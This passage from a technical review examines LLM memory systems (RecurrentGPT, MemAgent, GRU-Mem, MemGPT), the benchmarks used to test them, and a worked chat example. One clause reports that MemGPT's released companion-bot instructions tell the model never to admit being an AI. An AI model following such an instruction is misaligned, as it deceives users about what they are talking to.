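Zhou and colleagues also report that RecurrentGPT's advantage grows with length. On coherence, its average lead over the rolling window was 70 points for the long novels and 65 for the short ones. But the long and short novels were in different genres, which could explain this small difference.

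RecurrentGPT does not compare the plan with other possible queries, such as the latest paragraph or the summary. The version without long-term memory retrieved nothing, so its lower coherence suggests that retrieved paragraphs helped, but does not show whether the plan was good at finding the right ones. A 6,000-word novel has only 15 to 30 paragraphs of 200 to 400 words each, so even a poor query would sometimes find a useful one.

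The paper's title refers to "(Arbitrarily) Long Text", but 6,000 words would fit many times over in a current model's context window. The annotators also judged overall impressions, and nobody checked whether a detail from the third paragraph was still correct in the twenty-fifth. That kind of accuracy is closer to what a chat user needs.

For interactive fiction, the evidence is a small user study without published scores. Players liked being able to type their own actions. Zhou and colleagues also found that the story was sometimes inconsistent and some options made little sense.

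### How errors build up in a rewritten summary

A detail from the first chapter stays in the summary only if it survives every rewrite. Suppose each rewrite independently keeps a given detail with a probability of 98%. The chance that the detail survives n rewrites is then 0.98^n, which is about 60% after 25 rewrites, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. In practice, the probability varies between details, since a model is unlikely to drop the heroine's name but may drop an object such as a key in the first rewrite.

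A rewrite can also change a detail instead of losing it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and found growing errors about when events happened and whether they were planned, uncertain or real. In one example, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. The paper then gave three models a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and measured how often they failed on a later task:

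| Model | Extra failures with a distorted memory | Extra failures with the memory removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.0 points | 99.5 points |
| Qwen | 83.8 points | 92.8 points |
| Llama | 92.2 points | 94.9 points |

The removal figures cover only questions that needed the missing information. On this evidence, a distorted memory is nearly as damaging as a missing one, and users may find the distortion harder to notice because the model still has specific information to use in its answer.

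Repeated summarizing tends to replace unusual details with common ones. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which promotes its own store of separate facts, placed 20 unusual project decisions in an 88-turn conversation and then summarized it repeatedly as work continued. The decisions included using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 and setting a latency limit of 73 milliseconds instead of the usual 100. The paper reports that such decisions drifted back to the common default with no sign that anything had changed. The same could happen to a user's unusual preferences, which are often the ones most worth remembering.

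Errors can also compound. If RecurrentGPT's summary wrongly states that Mara's brother already has the key, ChatGPT may write a scene in which he uses it. That scene goes into the store as a genuine paragraph, and the next summary has two sources for the mistake. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that, for this reason, errors from repeated summarizing will grow faster than in proportion to the number of rewrites, while errors in a system that can go back to raw copies will stay roughly level. Loss of detail alone would not produce that acceleration, because later rewrites have fewer details left to remove, as in the 98% example.

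*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) supports the idea that old mistakes influence new ones. It tested several rules for updating notes in agents that write down lessons from past tasks. Agents scored 43.2 under the default rule, which let the model rewrite old notes. The score rose to 50.0 when the model could only add notes, and to 70.0 when it could not see the old notes while writing new ones. The paper names rewriting as the most damaging single step, but hiding the old notes made a larger difference in these scores. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to summaries of conversations, because the notes were lessons from tasks.

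RecurrentGPT has some protection against errors spreading through its summary. Its prompt asks ChatGPT to leave most of the summary alone and to justify each deletion, and Zhou and colleagues expected human writers to catch mistakes early. It also keeps the original paragraphs, but it uses them to correct the summary only when the two it retrieves happen to cover the error. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking the changing memory against an unalterable log at regular intervals. Errors can also spread in MemGPT, which keeps a running summary of messages that have left its prompt.

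### Training a model to keep a running memory

Another remedy is to train the model on the rewriting itself, which RecurrentGPT did not do. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to questions about very long documents. The model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. At each step it receives the question, the next chunk and its current memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the final memory alone. MemAgent has no store to search, so it cannot retrieve anything dropped from the memory.

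Yu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and an attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, so if one attempt in four succeeds, it receives +0.75 and the others receive −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including the intermediate memories, and makes the text of the failed attempts less likely, so nobody has to label which memories were good.

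Yu and colleagues trained the models on documents of about 60,000 tokens, then tested them on documents of up to 3.5 million tokens. The test used multi-hop questions, with the evidence hidden among irrelevant passages. For comparison, they gave the full documents to models without the memory procedure. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and 7B and 14B mean 7 and 14 billion parameters.

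| Model | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens | 3.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent 7B | 81.25 | 79.69 | 74.22 | 71.88 |
| MemAgent 14B | 80.47 | 81.25 | 75.78 | 71.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B | 75.00 | 44.53 | 2.34 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B-1M | 60.16 | 50.00 | 0.00 | Not tested |

The Qwen2.5 models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their collapse doesn't show how current models handle long prompts. MemAgent's scores are more informative. Its accuracy fell by only 9 points on a document of 3.5 million tokens, which requires about 700 rewrites. This implies that a rewrite loses a needed fact perhaps a few hundredths of a percent of the time, far below the 2% in the earlier example.

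Most of this stability came from the training. Without it, the same procedure still beat the base models, but its accuracy fell substantially as the documents grew. On LongBench-QA, where the texts are shorter and contain more relevant information, the untrained procedure improved answers little or made them worse. With training, the 14B model scored 51.0 there, against 42.0 for its base model. Of these systems, the untrained procedure is the closest to RecurrentGPT's summary, which also relies on prompting alone.

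Yu and colleagues also checked whether early facts were more likely to disappear. They placed one group of key facts at the start of the document and the other at the end, so that the early facts had to survive almost every rewrite. Accuracy was on average slightly higher than with the facts in random positions, so there was no sign of a large loss. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per length, so a difference of two or three points would be only three or four questions.

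MemAgent rewrites its memory after every chunk, even one with nothing relevant in it. In *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the memory often filled with irrelevant text and reached its 1,024-token limit early. In their system, GRU-Mem, the model marks whether each new chunk contains useful information. If it marks a chunk as not useful, the program keeps the old memory word for word, so that chunk cannot introduce a copying error. The model can also mark the evidence as sufficient and stop reading.

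Training these decisions takes more supervision than MemAgent needs, because it requires knowing which chunks contain the evidence. The model receives +1 for each correct decision to update or not and −1 for each wrong one. It also loses 0.75 for stopping too early and 0.5 for stopping too late. When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for update decisions, the model went back to updating on irrelevant chunks.

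The benefit depended on model size. With 3 billion parameters and the stopping rule off, accuracy rose from 63.87% to 69.04% on multi-hop questions, and from 44.42% to 91.41% on the hardest test of finding one hidden item among many similar ones. With 7 billion parameters, multi-hop accuracy hardly changed (76.07% to 75.59%), and on one of the hidden-item tests it fell from 75.78% to 67.52%. The speed gain was more consistent. For documents of 896,000 tokens with all the evidence in the first fifth, the 7B model with the stopping rule on took 455 seconds instead of 1,692, with 78.12% accuracy against MemAgent's 80.47%.

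Both trained systems receive the question before they start reading, so they can discard everything unrelated to it. A chat agent has to select what to keep before it receives the user's question. Training might still teach a model which kinds of detail tend to matter later, but neither experiment tested that.

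## MemGPT: memory tiers that the model manages itself

MemGPT keeps a running summary, as RecurrentGPT does, and a searchable log of past messages, as MemoryBank does. It also has a block of notes that the language model edits during the conversation. The model manages most of this memory itself by writing function calls that save, correct and search text. *MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) bases the design on the way an operating system manages a computer's memory. A revised version (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, February 2024) explains what happens when the prompt fills up and reports new test scores.

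### Virtual memory and paging

A computer has a small amount of fast working memory (RAM) and a much larger, slower disk. Early programmers whose code did not fit in RAM had to swap pieces in and out by hand, a technique called overlays. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) dates demand paging, which automates this swapping, to the Atlas computer of 1961.

Demand paging lets a program run as if the machine had far more RAM than it does. The operating system divides the program's memory into pages, which are fixed-size blocks (often 4 kilobytes), and keeps some in RAM and the rest on disk. When the program uses an address whose page is on disk, the hardware raises a page fault. The operating system then pauses the program, moves another page out of RAM if there is no room, copies the needed page in, and resumes the program, which needs no code for any of this.

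MemGPT compares the prompt to RAM and external databases to disk. Removing old messages from a full prompt is like moving pages out of RAM, and a search that copies text back into the prompt is like handling a page fault.

The analogy is weakest at the page fault. The hardware detects every missing page because the program requests a specific address. A language model has no address for a message that has left its prompt, so it has to generate a search call, and nothing prevents it from answering without one. In this respect MemGPT is closer to overlays, in which the program had to move its own data.

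Mason's own system, Pichay, manages the prompts of coding agents. When it removes an old file from the prompt, it leaves a one-line note with the file's name and an instruction to read the file again if needed. In MemGPT, by contrast, the main hint about removed messages is the running summary. Chat messages are harder to label than files because a message has no name and may cover several subjects.

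Mason also objects that MemGPT removes messages only when the window is full, and that the model can save information but cannot release messages it no longer needs. Pichay removes file contents and other tool results once they are more than four user turns old, and it gives the model a function for releasing files sooner. The objection matters most for agents that read long files, because messages in ordinary chat are short and removing them early would free little space.

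### Inside and outside the prompt

MemGPT divides its memory into five parts, three of them inside the prompt:

| Part | Location | Contents | Writer | How the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Prompt | Rules and descriptions of the functions | Developer | Always visible |
| Working context | Prompt | Key facts about the user and the agent's persona | Model, by function call | Always visible |
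| Message queue | Prompt | A running summary, then recent messages, function calls and results | Program, with a model writing the summary | Visible until removed |
| Recall storage | Database | Every past message | Program | By search |
| Archival storage | Database | Texts of any length | Model, by function call | By search |

The two databases differ mainly in how they are filled. The program writes every message to recall storage automatically, so the log is complete even if the model never saves anything. Searching this log is raw-history retrieval. Archival storage holds only what the model saves and any documents a developer loads. In a chat, it can hold facts that don't fit in the working context.

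The working context has a fixed size. If the model tries to add a fact when there is no room, the program returns an error, and the model has to shorten something first. The working context serves the same purpose as MemoryBank's user portrait, but the model can correct a single line of it during a conversation.

The system instructions have to teach the model how to use its memory. PromptHub's *System instructions example for Letta (formerly MemGPT)* reproduces a released set, written for a companion chatbot. These instructions tell the model that it can see only recent messages, describe each kind of memory, and name the functions for reading and writing it. They call the working context "core memory" and divide it into one part about the persona and one about the user. The model also has a private "inner monologue" for planning, limited to 50 words. Much of the rest concerns role-play,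 including an instruction never to admit to being an AI.

### From a message to a reply

When a user sends a message, a component called the queue manager adds it to the message queue and saves a copy in recall storage. The program then joins the system instructions, working context and queue into one prompt and calls the model.

The model responds with a function call. In the original software, this includes ordinary replies. *MemGPT agents (legacy)*, documentation from Letta, the project that continues MemGPT, lists `send_message` as the only way to reach the user. A parser checks that the call is valid, and the program runs it. The result goes back into the queue, where the model can read it the next time it runs. Error messages go back the same way, so the model can correct a faulty call.

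In the revised paper's example of a search, a user mentions having gone to Six Flags, an amusement park, for a birthday. The model calls `recall_storage.search("six flags")`, and the program returns three dated messages, the oldest of which records that the user and a boyfriend named James first met there. The model then asks whether James came along and mentions that the two met at the park.

The model wrote the query "six flags" itself, as RecurrentGPT does with its plan, but the query is much shorter. The model reduced the user's message to the two words most likely to appear in old messages about the park. MemGPT supports search by keyword, embedding and date. Keyword search alone would have found all three messages, because each contains the phrase.

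A search can return more text than the prompt has room for, so the program divides the results into pages. The first page shows how many results there are, and the model can call the function again for the next page. The retrieved text enters the queue, where it takes up space and eventually leaves like any other message.

The Six Flags reply needs at least two calls to the model, one to write the search and one to write the message after reading the results. To get the second call, the model adds a flag to its search, `request_heartbeat=true`, which makes the program run the model again as soon as the search finishes. Without the flag, the model stops until the next event, such as a new message, a user logging in or a timer. With it, the model can search, read the results, search again for a name it found there, update the working context and only then reply. Each step adds time and expense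 because it is another call with the whole prompt, whereas MemoryBank needs only one call for a reply.

The model also uses functions to update the working context. In another example, it has stored "Boyfriend named James" and changes the entry to "Ex-boyfriend named James" when the user says that they have broken up. This avoids the problem that MemoryBank's forgetting rule has with outdated facts. The original messages remain in recall storage in case the user later asks about the relationship.

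Such an edit can also lose information. In an example from the first version of the paper, a user says he dislikes horror movies and prefers romantic comedies. The model replaces "I watch horror movies" with "I like romantic comedies". The new entry is correct, but it leaves out the dislike, which might matter for a later recommendation. The model could still find it by searching recall storage, if something in the conversation prompted it to search.

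### When the prompt fills up

The queue manager also controls overflow. In the revised paper's example, it issues a warning when the prompt reaches 70% of the context window and flushes messages at 100%. The flush removes messages amounting to half the window. A model then writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages, and the program puts it at the front of the queue.

The GPT-4 model in these tests had a window of 8,192 tokens, so the warning would come at about 5,734 tokens and the flush would remove about 4,096. That is about 80 messages at 50 tokens each, the average that Packer and colleagues assume. The next table adds assumptions of 1,000 tokens for system instructions (roughly the paper's figure), 500 for working context and 200 for the summary.

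| Moment | Tokens in the prompt | Messages in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5,734 | About 85 |
| First flush begins | 8,192 | About 134 |
| First flush ends | 4,296 | About 52 |
| Next warning | 5,734 | About 81 |
| Next flush begins | 8,192 | About 130 |

The model gets its first warning about 49 messages before the flush. At that point, the prompt still contains every message that the flush will remove, so the model can copy important facts to the working context or archival storage without searching for them. In the paper's first example, the model responds to a warning by recording that the user enjoys Formula 1 and other fast, exciting activities. The model can also save facts without waiting for a warning.

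These numbers are the best case. Function calls and search results also take up space in the queue, so a model that searches often will reach the flush sooner. The model's reply must fit in the window too, so a working program would have to flush before 100%.

Flushed messages leave the prompt but stay in recall storage indefinitely, which is the main difference from a system that relies on a summary alone. MemGPT's summary can lose details or acquire errors in the same ways as RecurrentGPT's, but more slowly. Under the assumptions above, a conversation of 1,000 messages would go through about 12 flushes, each producing a new summary. If the summary drops the date of a visit, the model can still search recall storage for it. A wrong date is a bigger problem than a missing one, because nothing would prompt the model to search.

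### The Deep Memory Retrieval test

Packer and colleagues tested recall on Multi-Session Chat, a collection of conversations that Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) paid crowdworkers to write for *Beyond Goldfish Memory*. Two workers played characters described in a few sentences and chatted as if getting to know each other. Later sessions resumed the conversation as if hours or days had passed. Different workers could play the same character in different sessions, so they worked from written summaries of the earlier sessions. Each test conversation has five sessions and about 66 messages in all.

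For each conversation in the new test, Deep Memory Retrieval, a language model wrote a question that only someone who knew the earlier sessions could answer. The dataset the team released has 500 questions, according to the *MemGPT* page on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference. The paper also reports ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the answer in the same order.

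The revised paper gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MemGPT | ROUGE-L alone | ROUGE-L with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% | 0.394 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% | 0.296 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% | 0.359 | 0.827 |

MemGPT's large gains came from a comparison that favored it. The models without MemGPT saw only a summary of the earlier sessions, while MemGPT could search every message. If the summary left out the name of a character's dog, even a very capable model without MemGPT could not answer a question about it.

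Packer and colleagues also used different prompts. They told the models without MemGPT to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information, but told MemGPT to give its best guess. This favored MemGPT, because a guess about a favorite drink or pet would sometimes be right and "NO ANSWER" could never count as correct. A judge as lenient as the one that Penfield Labs tested on LoCoMo would widen the gap.

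This difference may help explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, scored highest of the models tested without MemGPT. GPT-4 may have more often followed the instruction to decline, while GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed. The published scores don't separate the effect of the prompts from that of searching.

The first version of the paper reported a much smaller advantage:

| Version | Text that GPT-4 saw without MemGPT | GPT-4 alone | With MemGPT |
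|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Summary of all five sessions | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| 2023 | Summary of four sessions and full text of the fifth | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| 2024 | Summary of earlier sessions | 32.1% | 92.5% |

Between the two versions, the score for GPT-4 with a summary fell by almost half, while MemGPT's rose by ten points. A shorter summary, a different prompt or a change in the judging could each have contributed. MemGPT's lead was smallest in the second row, where giving GPT-4 one of the five sessions in full reduced it to 3.2 points, or 16 questions out of 500. That difference could be due to chance.

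### The missing baseline

Neither version of the paper gives scores for the most obvious alternative, putting the whole conversation in the prompt. Xu and colleagues report that their conversations average 1,614 tokens, which is about a fifth of GPT-4's window in these tests and little more than 1% of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens. These models could all have read the full history without outside memory.

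Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, ran that comparison. Zep is a commercial memory system that stores facts from conversations as a graph. They tested it on the same 500 conversations, alongside two simpler methods, and compared the results with MemGPT's published score:

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Session summaries | 78.6% | 88.0% |
| MemGPT, as published | 93.4% | Not reproduced |
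| Full conversation in the prompt | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Zep | 94.8% | 98.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo scored one point higher than MemGPT when given the full conversation in its prompt. On 500 questions, that is a difference of about five answers, which is too small to show that either method is better. MemGPT's 93.4% is therefore roughly what the model could achieve by reading the history without a memory system.

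The comparison is not exact, because Rasmussen and colleagues used their own prompts and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, while the revised MemGPT paper used a November 2023 version. They write that they could not reproduce MemGPT's result with GPT-4o mini because the published description of the method lacked detail.

Rasmussen and colleagues work for the company that sells Zep, a rival to MemGPT, so they had an interest in making MemGPT look ordinary. Their full-conversation result is still believable because it makes Zep look ordinary too. Zep scored 0.4 points higher than the full conversation with one model, a difference of about two answers, and 0.2 points higher with the other, a difference of about one. Rasmussen and colleagues concede that the test is inadequate for judging memory systems.

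With their session summaries, GPT-4 Turbo scored 78.6%, more than twice the 35.3% that Packer and colleagues reported for the same family of models with a summary. Five separate summaries may keep more detail than one summary of everything, and the prompts probably differed as well. Still, this score and the 63.0% for GPT-4 in the first version of the MemGPT paper suggest that the summary baseline in the revised paper was unusually weak, which probably explains much of the 58-point gain for GPT-4 Turbo.

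Rasmussen and colleagues also found problems with the questions. Each asks for a single fact, so none requires combining information from several sessions. Some refer to a "weird hobby" or a "favorite drink to relax with", although nobody in the conversation described the hobby or drink that way.

Deep Memory Retrieval therefore supports only the conclusion that a model answers questions about details better when it can search the original messages than when it has just a short summary. It doesn't show whether MemGPT's tiers and function calls improve on a single search of the same messages, because the published comparison doesn't include such a search. A later section covers tests that include one.

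### Conversation openers

In the second chat test, MemGPT had to start a new session with a message that drew on what it knew about the user. Packer and colleagues compared each opener with the written description of the user's character. One score measures the opener's similarity to the closest fact in the description, and another averages its similarity to the three closest facts. With GPT-4, MemGPT scored 0.868 and 0.843, while openers by the human workers scored 0.800 on both.

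An opener can score well on these measures by mentioning many facts without being engaging. In one example, the user is studying for the LSAT, a law school entrance test, and likes both coffee and tea. The human worker asked when the test was. MemGPT mentioned brewing tea, asked about the user's coffee and brought up studying for the LSAT. MemGPT's opener covers more of the user's description, but many people would find the human one more natural.

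The first version of the paper also removed parts of MemGPT to see how much each contributed, which makes this its most useful test of the tiers:

| Memory available | Closest fact | Average of closest three |
|---|---|---|
| Working context and recall storage | 0.817 | 0.787 |
| Working context only | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Recall storage only | 0.749 | 0.738 |

Removing recall storage made no real difference, but removing the working context lowered both scores. With only recall storage, MemGPT produced a generic greeting that suggested a chat about "the world of shared ideas". The information was in the log, but the model generally did not search it before writing an opener. The start of a new session does not prompt a search the way a question about last week's conversation does.

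This is good evidence for keeping some facts permanently in the prompt. It also shows a practical drawback of leaving the search to the model, which may not recognize that something is missing. MemoryBank avoids this problem by searching on every turn.

### Questions about documents

Packer and colleagues also tested MemGPT on documents, using general-knowledge questions with answers in Wikipedia. They compared it with language models running without MemGPT, using the same retriever for both, a dense search with OpenAI embeddings. The models without MemGPT received a fixed number of top-ranked documents in their prompts, while MemGPT had the whole collection in archival storage and could search it repeatedly, with new queries or further pages of results.

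The right document was often not among the first dozen results. A model that saw only the top ten would miss it, while MemGPT could keep requesting pages of results until it reached the document. But MemGPT often stopped too early, asking the user to narrow the question after a few pages of irrelevant results. No user was there to reply, so the test counted this as a failure, although asking might have been sensible in a real conversation.

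In the first version of the paper, MemGPT's average accuracy was below GPT-4's and above GPT-3.5's. Its accuracy stayed level as the number of documents grew, while the models alone improved with more documents until their windows were full. After that, the program had to shorten each document to fit them all in, and accuracy fell because this sometimes removed the answer. MemGPT also had less room for documents at any one time, because its instructions and function descriptions took up part of the window.

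Each point on the accuracy curves is based on 50 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The two sides had different prompts here as well, and the judge marked the reply "INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION" as wrong. This test gives little support for the idea that a model searches more thoroughly when it controls the search.

### Nested key-value lookup

MemGPT did best on an artificial task that requires several lookups in a row. The model receives a key, which is a long random identifier, and has to find the value paired with it in a list. In the nested version, that value may also be a key with its own value. Suppose the list pairs A with D, D with F, and F with K. Given A, the model has to follow the pairs to K, then check that K is not also a key.

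Packer and colleagues used 140 pairs, about 8,000 tokens in total, and tested zero to four levels of nesting with 30 arrangements of the list. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 0% at the first level, usually because it returned the first value it found. GPT-4 handled more nesting, but its accuracy reached 0% by the third level according to the revised paper, or the fourth according to the first version. MemGPT with GPT-4 was unaffected by the number of levels.

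Here the benefit came from chained function calls rather than extra space, since the whole list fit in GPT-4's window. GPT-4 alone had to follow the chain through the list and produce the final value in one response. MemGPT split the task into separate searches. Each search returned a single pair, and the model then only had to search for the new value.

Chat questions can have the same structure. To answer "Where does my sister's boss live?", an agent may first have to find out who the boss is and then search for that person. A single search with the user's message might find neither fact. Random identifiers make the search unusually easy, though, because each one either matches exactly or does not. With ordinary language, the agent also has to recognize which of several similar messages contains the fact it needs next.

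MemGPT was less reliable on this task with GPT-4 Turbo, and its accuracy declined as the nesting deepened. Stopping even one lookup early gives a wrong answer, so the chance of error grows with each level. A model that correctly continues to the next lookup 90% of the time would complete four in a row only about 66% of the time.

### Dependence on function calling

All of MemGPT's memory operations except the automatic log and flush depend on the model writing correct function calls. In 2023, few models could do that. In the first version of the paper, Packer and colleagues report that GPT-4 models trained for function calling rarely made mistakes with MemGPT's functions, but that GPT-3.5 and the most popular versions of Llama 2 70B, an open model, consistently wrote incorrect calls. The Llama 2 models also sometimes called functions that did not exist. They considered the dependence on proprietary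 GPT-4 models a significant limitation.

MemGPT recalls less when the model is worse at writing function calls. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored 66.9% on Deep Memory Retrieval, about 26 points lower than with GPT-4, although both models had access to the same messages. MemoryBank is less exposed to this problem because its program runs the search whether or not the model can write a valid call.

These scores are out of date. Newer models have replaced every model in the tests, and current ones routinely make long series of valid function calls. They also no longer have the windows of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens that made MemGPT necessary for a long chat. A modern window could hold more than a hundred Multi-Session Chat conversations.

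GPT-4 could write valid calls, but it still did not search before greeting a returning user, and it stopped document searches after a few pages. Beyond following the format of a call, the model has to detect when its prompt lacks something it should search for, often with no sign in the prompt that anything is missing.

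## One conversation run through the three designs

The conversation in this section is invented. It is an illustration, not an experiment, so the search results are guesses at what each system would plausibly return. A user talks with an assistant about 50 times a day for three weeks, and five of her messages matter here:

| Day | Message |
|---|---|
| 1 (Friday) | "I'm allergic to peanuts. What snacks could I take to work?" |
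| 3 (Sunday) | "My sister Ana has gone vegetarian." |
| 10 (Sunday) | "Which snacks did you suggest for work?" |
| 20 (Wednesday) | "Ana is coming on Saturday." |
| 22 (Friday) | "What shall I cook on Saturday?" |

A good answer to the last message depends on three facts: Ana is coming, she is vegetarian, and the user has a peanut allergy. (In the first section's example, Ana had the allergy.) Finding only some of these facts can be worse than finding none. An assistant that finds Ana's diet but not the user's allergy might suggest pad thai with tofu, which usually comes with crushed peanuts. The day 10 message matters only for MemoryBank's forgetting rule.

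We assume that everything from before day 21 has left the prompt. At 50 tokens a message, this would happen in MemGPT with the 8,192-token window used in its original tests. The whole conversation is about 105,000 tokens, so many current models could read all of it without a search.

### MemoryBank: searching with the question

By day 22, MemoryBank has stored every turn with its date, along with 21 daily event summaries. If the program adds no earlier turns to the query, it is only the user's question, "What shall I cook on Saturday?"

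This query shares the word "Saturday" with the day 20 turn, so the search probably returns that turn. The query also resembles anything the user has said about cooking, which over three weeks might include a question about leftover rice and a complaint about a slow cooker. The peanut turn is also about food, but it asks for work snacks, so it is not an especially close match. The turn about Ana's diet mentions neither cooking nor Saturday.

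Suppose the search returns the day 20 turn, the leftover rice and the slow cooker. The prompt now includes the fact that Ana is coming, and a search for her name would probably find her diet. But MemoryBank does not search a second time, so the two dietary facts can reach the prompt only through the global event summary or the user portrait.

The global summary might well contain them, but a fact from day 1 has to remain after two rounds of condensing, the second of which reduces three weeks to one short text. If that text includes "allergic to peanuts; sister Ana is vegetarian", the reply can take everything into account. If it has only "enjoys cooking and talks about her family", the model might suggest roast chicken. The portrait is less likely to include the allergy, because the model is instructed to write a "highly concise and general summary of the user's personality".

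A careful model could also ask whether Ana or the user avoids any foods. That would prevent a bad suggestion, although the user would have to repeat what she had already told it.

*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between a question and the memory it depends on "cue-trigger semantic disconnect". In its example, a user who wants to avoid distractions before an exam asks later whether to start a new TV series. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to the dinner. Several memory systems could name a user's tree-nut allergy when asked about it, but then recommended macarons, which contain almond flour.

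The macaron case is difficult because neither text contains the fact about baking that links them. The language model probably knows that fact, but the search runs before the model sees the allergy. On the 125 tasks of the InMind test, GPT-5-mini answered 84.0% correctly when the stored fact it needed was in its prompt, but no method that had to retrieve the fact got above 16.0%. Retrieval is harder in those tasks than for the dinner question, because the researchers had discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidates for having an obvious match between question and fact.

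With forgetting switched on, some of these turns may no longer be in the store. The table applies MemoryBank's formula, R = e^(−t/S), with time in days and in weeks, since the unit is unknown. The question on day 10 about snacks counts as one recall of the allergy turn, which raises its S to 2:

| Turn | Days since last recall | S | R on day 22, t in days | R on day 22, t in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
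| Peanut allergy (day 1) | 12 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.42 |
| Ana's diet (day 3) | 19 | 1 | 0.000000006 | 0.07 |
| Ana's visit (day 20) | 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

If R is the chance of keeping a memory and time is measured in days, even the two-day-old message about Ana's visit has only about a one-in-seven chance of still being there. The figure for the allergy is generous because it assumes that the turn lasted until its recall on day 10, even though its R just before then was about 0.0001.

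Ana's visit scores highest with either unit, though it is the only one of the three facts that will stop mattering after the weekend. Zhong and colleagues describe the rule for individual memories and do not mention applying it to the global summary, so a dietary fact that reached the summary might outlast the turn it came from.

### RecurrentGPT: searching with yesterday's plan

Zhou and colleagues built RecurrentGPT to write fiction, so this run needs an adaptation they did not publish. Each exchange with the user replaces a paragraph of the novel. After every reply, the model rewrites its running summary and plans the next reply. The program stores each exchange in full and puts the user's new message into the prompt with the plan.

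Late on day 21, the user mentions a sore calf after a run. The model suggests some stretches and writes a plan for its next reply: "Ask whether the calf feels better. If it does, suggest an easy run for the weekend." The next morning she asks what to cook on Saturday.

The program searches with the plan about her calf and gets back two exchanges about running. Her question has no effect on the search, because the model wrote the plan before she asked. A good model would ignore the plan and answer the question, but it would have only the summary of the conversation so far to work from.

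That summary is less likely than MemoryBank's to contain the allergy. By day 22 the model has rewritten the summary about 1,050 times, once per exchange, and it could easily judge a peanut allergy unnecessary if it hasn't come up for a while. If both dietary facts are gone from the summary, the model can't take them into account in its reply, even though the exchanges are still in the store.

RecurrentGPT's three alternative plans would cover more possibilities than one, but the user could still ask about something else. If she wrote her own plan, it would probably just be her question, so the program would search with the same words as MemoryBank.

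A plan makes a much better query when the subject stays the same. Suppose day 21 had ended with the user worrying about Saturday's dinner. The model might then have planned to "suggest dishes for Ana's visit and check what she and the user can eat". This query includes Ana's name and mentions what people can eat, so it is more likely than "What shall I cook on Saturday?" to find the two dietary facts. After a change of subject, the query is only one message behind. Once the model has answered the dinner question, it can write a plan about the dinner, and the next search may find Ana's diet, though the model may already have recommended the chicken.

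The obvious fix is for the model to write its plan for the reply after reading the new message, along with the running summary and the latest exchange. The program searches with that plan, and the model then writes the reply and the new summary in a second call. This changes the published design, in which the model writes both the text and the next plans in one call.

With the repair, the model might write: "Suggest a Saturday dinner for the user and her sister Ana. Check whether Ana follows a diet and whether the user has any allergies." The Hugging Face copy of the code retrieves only two stored texts, and here they could be the two the reply needs, from days 1 and 3.

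This depends on the summary still mentioning that Ana is coming. Otherwise, the model might plan "an easy weekend dinner" and add a general reminder to check for allergies and diets. The search could return the same two exchanges, but nothing in them would connect Ana's diet to Saturday. The exchange from day 20 would make that connection, but it would rank third and the search returns only two.

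### MemGPT: searching in steps

On day 1, MemGPT's model replies with snack ideas and saves "Allergic to peanuts" to its working context. On day 3, it does not save Ana's diet, perhaps because the fact is about somebody else. The program records every message in recall storage anyway.

On day 22, the prompt contains the allergy but nothing about Ana's visit or her diet. The model reads the question and decides to search. With the function names in Letta's documentation, a successful run looks like this:

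| Model call | New text in the prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question about Saturday | `conversation_search("Saturday")` |
| 2 | The day 20 message, and messages about other Saturdays | `conversation_search("Ana")` |
| 3 | The day 3 message, and other messages about Ana | `send_message`, with a suggestion of mushroom lasagne |

The model set `request_heartbeat=true` on both searches. Its reply takes all three facts into account. The model did not need to search for the allergy, and it could search for "Ana" only because the first search had returned her name.

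The second search could still miss the message about the sister's diet. If the user often talks about her sister, dozens of messages may contain Ana's name, and the one about her diet could be on the third page of results. A narrower query, such as "Ana food", might rank it higher. In the document tests by Packer and colleagues, the model often stopped after a few pages, and it could do the same here.

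The failed run has the same messages, but on day 1 the model answers the question about snacks without saving the allergy. Later that day, the program warns that the prompt is filling up, and the model again saves nothing. The message mentioning the allergy leaves the prompt on day 2. By day 22, the running summary has been through about 26 versions and no longer mentions peanuts.

The model then makes the same two searches as before and finds that Ana is coming and that she is vegetarian. It suggests pad thai with tofu and crushed peanuts. The message about the allergy is still in recall storage, but nothing in the messages about Saturday or Ana hints at it, so the model would have had to search for "allergy" or "peanuts" without a cue.

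The model could also fail earlier, by treating "What shall I cook on Saturday?" as an ordinary recipe request and answering without a search.

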